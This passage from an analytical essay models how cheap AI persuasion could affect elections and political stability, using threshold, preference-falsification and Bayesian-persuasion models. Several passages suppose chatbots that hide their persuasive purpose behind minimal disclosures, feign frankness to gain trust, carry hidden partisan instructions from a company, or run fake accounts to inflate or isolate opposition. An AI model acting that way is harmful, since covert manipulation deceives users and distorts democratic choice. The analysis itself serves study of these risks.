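Advertisers responded to banner blindness by paying for articles and posts that look like ordinary content. Political persuaders have similar reasons to disguise their messages. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the full disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. An organisation that concealed its purpose would avoid this reaction. Users do notice concealed persuasion a little, as the eight-week stealth experiment found, but far less than an open attempt.

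A campaign could also comply with a disclosure rule without doing much to put people on their guard. For example, the notice "This assistant shares information on behalf of Citizens for Lower Rents" names the sponsor but does not mention any instruction to change the user's mind. A chatbot might even gain trust by appearing frank, admitting its purpose and conceding a few points to the other side. No published experiment seems to have tested these responses. The experiment's finding that disclosure halved persuasion is therefore an estimate for people who are seeing the disclosure for the first time and whose persuader has not yet adjusted to it.

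Persuaders can also use resistance to their advantage. A politician who tells supporters that every critical source is biased gives them the same kind of warning that DiGiuseppe and Robison gave their participants. Trump has often called AI systems "woke", and prominent Democrats have criticised them for reproducing prejudices about race and sex. If such claims spread, it may become harder for an opposing chatbot to persuade each party's supporters, and harder for an accurate one to correct them. They would still be open to a chatbot they thought was on their side.

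## Models of when cheap persuasion destabilizes politics

The experiments on AI persuasion measure how much people's views change on average. Political stability also depends on whose views change and on what people believe others will do. Economists and sociologists study this with formal models, in which they work out the consequences of a few assumptions about behaviour. Researchers can use a model to identify what they would need to measure, but a model is not evidence that events will take a certain course.

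### Two sides competing for the same voters

Suppose two parties compete for a million voters, all of whom vote. Party A's chatbot reaches 10% of them and party B's reaches 8%. Each raises its party's support by 10 percentage points among the people it reaches. If the two effects simply add up, then:

net shift = (A's reach × A's effect) − (B's reach × B's effect) = 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 points

Chatbots persuade 10,000 of B's voters to switch to A and 8,000 of A's voters to switch to B. A's net gain of 2,000 votes shifts the margin between them by 4,000, so the 18,000 switches change the winner only if B would otherwise have won by fewer than 4,000 votes.

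| Case | A's reach and effect | B's reach and effect | Net shift to A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10%, 10 points | 8%, 10 points | 0.2 |
| Both reach five times as many people | 50%, 10 points | 40%, 10 points | 1.0 |
| Only A reaches five times as many | 50%, 10 points | 8%, 10 points | 4.2 |
| B has a better argument | 10%, 10 points | 8%, 15 points | −0.2 |
| B speaks too early and half its effect fades | 10%, 10 points | 8%, 5 points | 0.6 |

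Cheaper persuasion can increase one party's advantage even when both parties have it. If both reach five times as many people, a small advantage for one also grows fivefold. The shift is largest when only one party gains access, as might happen if a company gave its popular AI assistant hidden instructions to favor that party.

The prediction depends on the difference between the two parties in reach multiplied by effect, meaning the number of voters a party's messages reach times how much they persuade each voter. Sides and colleagues estimated this difference for American television advertising. Experiments have measured the effect of chatbots, but little is known about how many voters each party's chatbots reach.

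Even a change of winner is not instability if the losers accept it. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1991 that losers comply when they expect to do better by competing again than by fighting. In a simple version, they accept defeat if:

chance of winning a later election > chance of winning a fight − cost of fighting

The losses from fighting are measured as a fraction of what power is worth to a party. A party that has a 40% chance of winning a fight, and would lose a quarter of that value by fighting, accepts defeat if its chance of winning later is above 15%. A net shift of 0.2 points would barely affect this calculation, but a belief that the other side now controls what voters hear could affect it a great deal, even if the belief is false.

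### Thresholds for joining a riot

Revolts differ from elections because each person's decision depends on what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) describes each person by a threshold, the share of a group that must already be taking part before that person joins. He assumes that people can see how many others have joined and that thresholds stay the same as a riot develops.

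In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody will join a lone rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

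A campaign can therefore have a large average effect on willingness to riot without causing a riot. If messages lower the thresholds of the 50 most cautious people in the second crowd by 10 each, the average falls by 5, but the riot still stops at one person because nobody has a threshold of 1. A message that lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1 brings in everyone.

If F(x) is the share of the crowd with a threshold of x or less, and r is the share now rioting, then the share rioting at the next step is F(r). The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

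The spread of thresholds can matter as much as the average. Granovetter took thresholds that follow a bell curve around 25 and varied only their standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises towards 12.2, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six. Just above 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. Messages that make some people readier to riot and others equally less ready leave the average unchanged but widen the spread. So two campaigns that cancel out in an election could still make a riot more likely.

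Chance also affects the outcome. If 1% of a city's people are at each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather at random, 37% of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14% will contain exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of all crowds will produce at most one rioter, while others drawn from the same population may riot on a large scale.

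Some of this sensitivity comes from assuming that people act exactly when the number of participants reaches their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people occasionally join too early or hold back. Small errors of this kind, averaging 3% in one version, removed most of the unpredictability. Someone joining by mistake could also start a riot in a crowd where no one would otherwise go first. Outcomes then depended more on how strongly the group as a whole wanted to act, so average opinion may matter more than Granovetter's example suggests.

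Researchers need to measure the distribution of thresholds, especially among those who would act first. Granovetter acknowledges that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and the test he cites concerns contraception rather than riots. David Dozier used the dates when women in 18 Korean villages adopted family planning to predict adoption in five other villages. The threshold model predicted adoption better than standard methods only when the women's characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and nobody could have measured some of those characteristics in advance.

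The Russian network VK increased protest without turning its users against the government, which fits the idea that people were waiting for others to join, but the study of VK did not measure thresholds. An experiment in Hong Kong found the opposite of what threshold models assume. Before a march in 2016, Davide Cantoni and other economists told randomly chosen students how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Students who learned that more planned to attend than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt less needed. The march was legal, so marchers had less need for safety in numbers than rioters would.

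### Hidden opposition

People in Granovetter's crowd can see who has joined, but opponents of a repressive government often hide their views, so nobody knows how many others might act. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) bases a theory of revolution on the difference between people's private preferences, which they would express in a secret ballot, and the preferences they express in public. In the model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for supporting each side against the discomfort of hiding what they think. The rewards for supporting a side grow with its size.

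In one of Kuran's examples, everyone publicly supports the government at first. If people come to expect that less than 20% of the population supports the opposition, the opposition's support falls back to zero. If they expect more than 20%, it grows until it is unanimous. The percentages are weighted by influence, so an army officer in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village.

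Private opinion can then turn further against the government without causing a revolution. In a later version of the example, a fifth of the population fully supports the opposition's programme in private, but nobody wants to be the first to say so publicly. Kuran concludes that a change in private views can create the conditions for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. A sudden rise in the expected size of the opposition can start one, and so can a change in the rewards and punishments for joining it.

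This would explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini was predicting the Shah's fall in public but telling close associates that the Shah would stay in power. The Shah left the country in January 1979.

If Kuran is right, private conversations with a chatbot are a poor way to start a revolution, because nobody else can see that a user's views have changed. By contrast, the Twelve Articles of 1525 made it public that peasants in many places wanted the same things. AI could have more effect by encouraging visible acts, as it did when it got existing supporters to sign petitions, or by running fake accounts that make an opposition look larger. A government could also use fake accounts to make opponents feel alone.

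Kuran's prediction depends on how much opposition people are hiding and how large they think it is. Researchers can estimate the hidden part with indirect survey questions. In early 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues asked Russians how many politicians on a list they supported, without asking which ones, and included Vladimir Putin only on some randomly chosen lists. The difference in average counts between lists with and without Putin put his support at about 80%, within 10 percentage points of the figure from direct questions. But this method does not measure how much opposition people would have to expect before they started to join, so the theory is better at explaining revolutions afterwards than at predicting them.

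### A government that manages what citizens know

Citizens in Kuran's model misjudge the opposition because its supporters hide their views. In *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013), the economist Chris Edmond models a government that misleads citizens about its own strength. The government falls if enough people act against it, but only it knows how many that would take. Each citizen has a slightly different impression of its strength, and the government can pay to make itself look stronger to all of them. Citizens know it has a motive to do this but can't see how much it has done, so they can't fully correct for it.

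Edmond distinguishes the amount of information from its reliability. Once citizens have enough information, adding more can help the government survive, because people respond more strongly to what they see, including the bias. Making the information more reliable, meaning harder for the government to bias, can then weaken the government. Under the dictatorships of the early twentieth century, radio and mass newspapers brought more information but made it less reliable, and both changes helped the rulers. Social media also brought more information, but from sources that governments found harder to control, so the increase in quantity could help governments while the increase in reliability could weaken them.

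AI could make politics more or less stable. A state that controlled the main chatbots could cheaply make itself look unshakeable, which might prevent revolts and keep a bad government in power. Independent chatbots might help people see how weak their government was. The evidence on mobile internet fits this distinction, since 3G lowered approval of governments only where the state did not censor the internet.

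The radio studies can't test the model directly because they don't measure how accurately citizens judge a government's strength or how much it costs to distort that judgment.

### An audience that knows the sender's motives

A sender can influence people who reason perfectly and know exactly what the sender wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants to convict everyone and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. "Bayesian" means that the judge updates beliefs by the rules of probability.

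Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and that the judge convicts anyone whose chance of guilt is at least 50%. Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a cruder investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and correctly gives each of these 60 people a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts them all.

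The prosecutor chooses the investigation but has to report its result honestly. The judge initially thinks each of the 100 defendants has a 30% chance of being guilty. After the investigation, the judge puts that chance at 50% for 60 of them and zero for the other 40, which still averages 30%. A survey of average opinion would find no effect, although convictions rose from none to 60.

In practice, senders can often interfere with the reports that people rely on. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* extends the model to a report that the sender sometimes gets to dictate. In the courtroom example, suppose the prosecutor can sometimes secretly overrule the investigators, and always declares those defendants guilty. If this happens in fewer than three cases in seven (about 43%), the prosecutor can make up for it with a stricter investigation and still get 60 convictions. Above that level, more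 than 30 innocent people are declared guilty however strict the investigation is. A defendant declared guilty is then more likely to be innocent than guilty, so the judge convicts nobody.

A source can therefore lose some credibility without losing any influence, and then suddenly lose all its influence. The same could happen to an honest election authority. If people come to think that someone often dictates its announcements, its true results may no longer persuade the losers.

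The key quantity is the gap between how biased people think a source is and how biased it really is. Experiments that measured parts of this gap found that real audiences do not resemble the judge. People were poor at telling whether a persuader had lied to them, and they did not fully allow for a chatbot's hidden purpose until researchers told them about it. No one knows how much people would discount what a chatbot says after years of using it.

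### Elites that shape opinion in advance

In all these models, the sender wants something from the audience now. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) considers a ruling elite that also prepares public opinion for decisions it might make later. The elite chooses between two policies, needs majority support for the one it wants, and can pay to change people's views. Changing twice as many people's views costs more than twice as much. Events may change which policy the elite wants, but public opinion stays the same unless the elite pays to change it.

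As an invented example, suppose a government values getting its preferred policy at 1, and changing the minds of a share x of the public costs it 10x². Changing the minds of a tenth of the public costs 0.1, and a fifth costs 0.4. The government wants a policy that 70% of people support, but there is an even chance that it will want the opposite next year, its last in power.

If the government does nothing now, it has a 50% chance of needing to spend 0.4 next year to bring support down to half, so its expected cost is 0.2. Reducing support for its own policy to about 63% now lowers the total expected cost to 0.13 (about 0.04 now and an expected 0.09 next year). Kunievsky calls this incentive a "polarization pull". A single ruling elite benefits from an evenly divided public because it can then create a majority for either policy at little cost.

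Cheaper persuasion makes this strategy worthwhile in more situations. If the price halves, the government in the example still aims for 63%, because its costs fall equally in both years. But a government with 90% support, which would have left opinion alone at the old price, now reduces its support to about 77%. In Kunievsky's numerical results, elites also intervene over a wider range of opinion as costs fall. A separate proof shows that cheaper persuasion makes each step larger, but it is less general because it holds the value of future opinion fixed, and that value also depends on the cost.

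Kunievsky also models two elites that take turns in power and always want opposite policies, and finds that this competition changes the incentives. Leaving the public evenly divided makes it easy for the rival to win a majority, so a government may prefer a "semi-lock", a majority just large enough that reversing it would cost the rival as much as the policy is worth.

With the invented numbers, that majority is 82%. Halving the cost of persuasion raises it to 95%, and below 40% of the original cost, even unanimous support is not safe. A moderate fall in cost could therefore encourage a government to build broader agreement, but a large enough fall removes the reason to try. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, opinion moves to an even split when costs are low, because neither elite can stop the other from reversing the shifts in opinion it produces.

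Polarization here means only that opinion is evenly divided, not that people hate each other. The model does not include revolts or leaders who refuse to leave office. An even split would make elections closer, so a net shift of 0.2 points would decide more of them, but a country can have close elections for decades without violence.

Two other assumptions probably exaggerate what elites could do. The first is that only the elite in power can persuade people, whereas real oppositions respond with persuasion of their own. The second is that opinion stays where the elite puts it, whereas most of the effect of a conversation with an AI fades within months. If opinion drifts back, a government has less reason to pay for shifts in opinion that it might need only later.

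The result depends on the cost of shifting the opinions of each additional share of the public, relative to the value of the policy. Kunievsky does not estimate this from data. The nearest measurement is Chen and colleagues' estimate of the cost per persuaded voter, but it covers one issue and people who were relatively easy to recruit. A government trying to persuade a fifth of the country would also have to reach people who ignore its advertisements, and nobody has measured how quickly the cost would rise as it tried to persuade more people.
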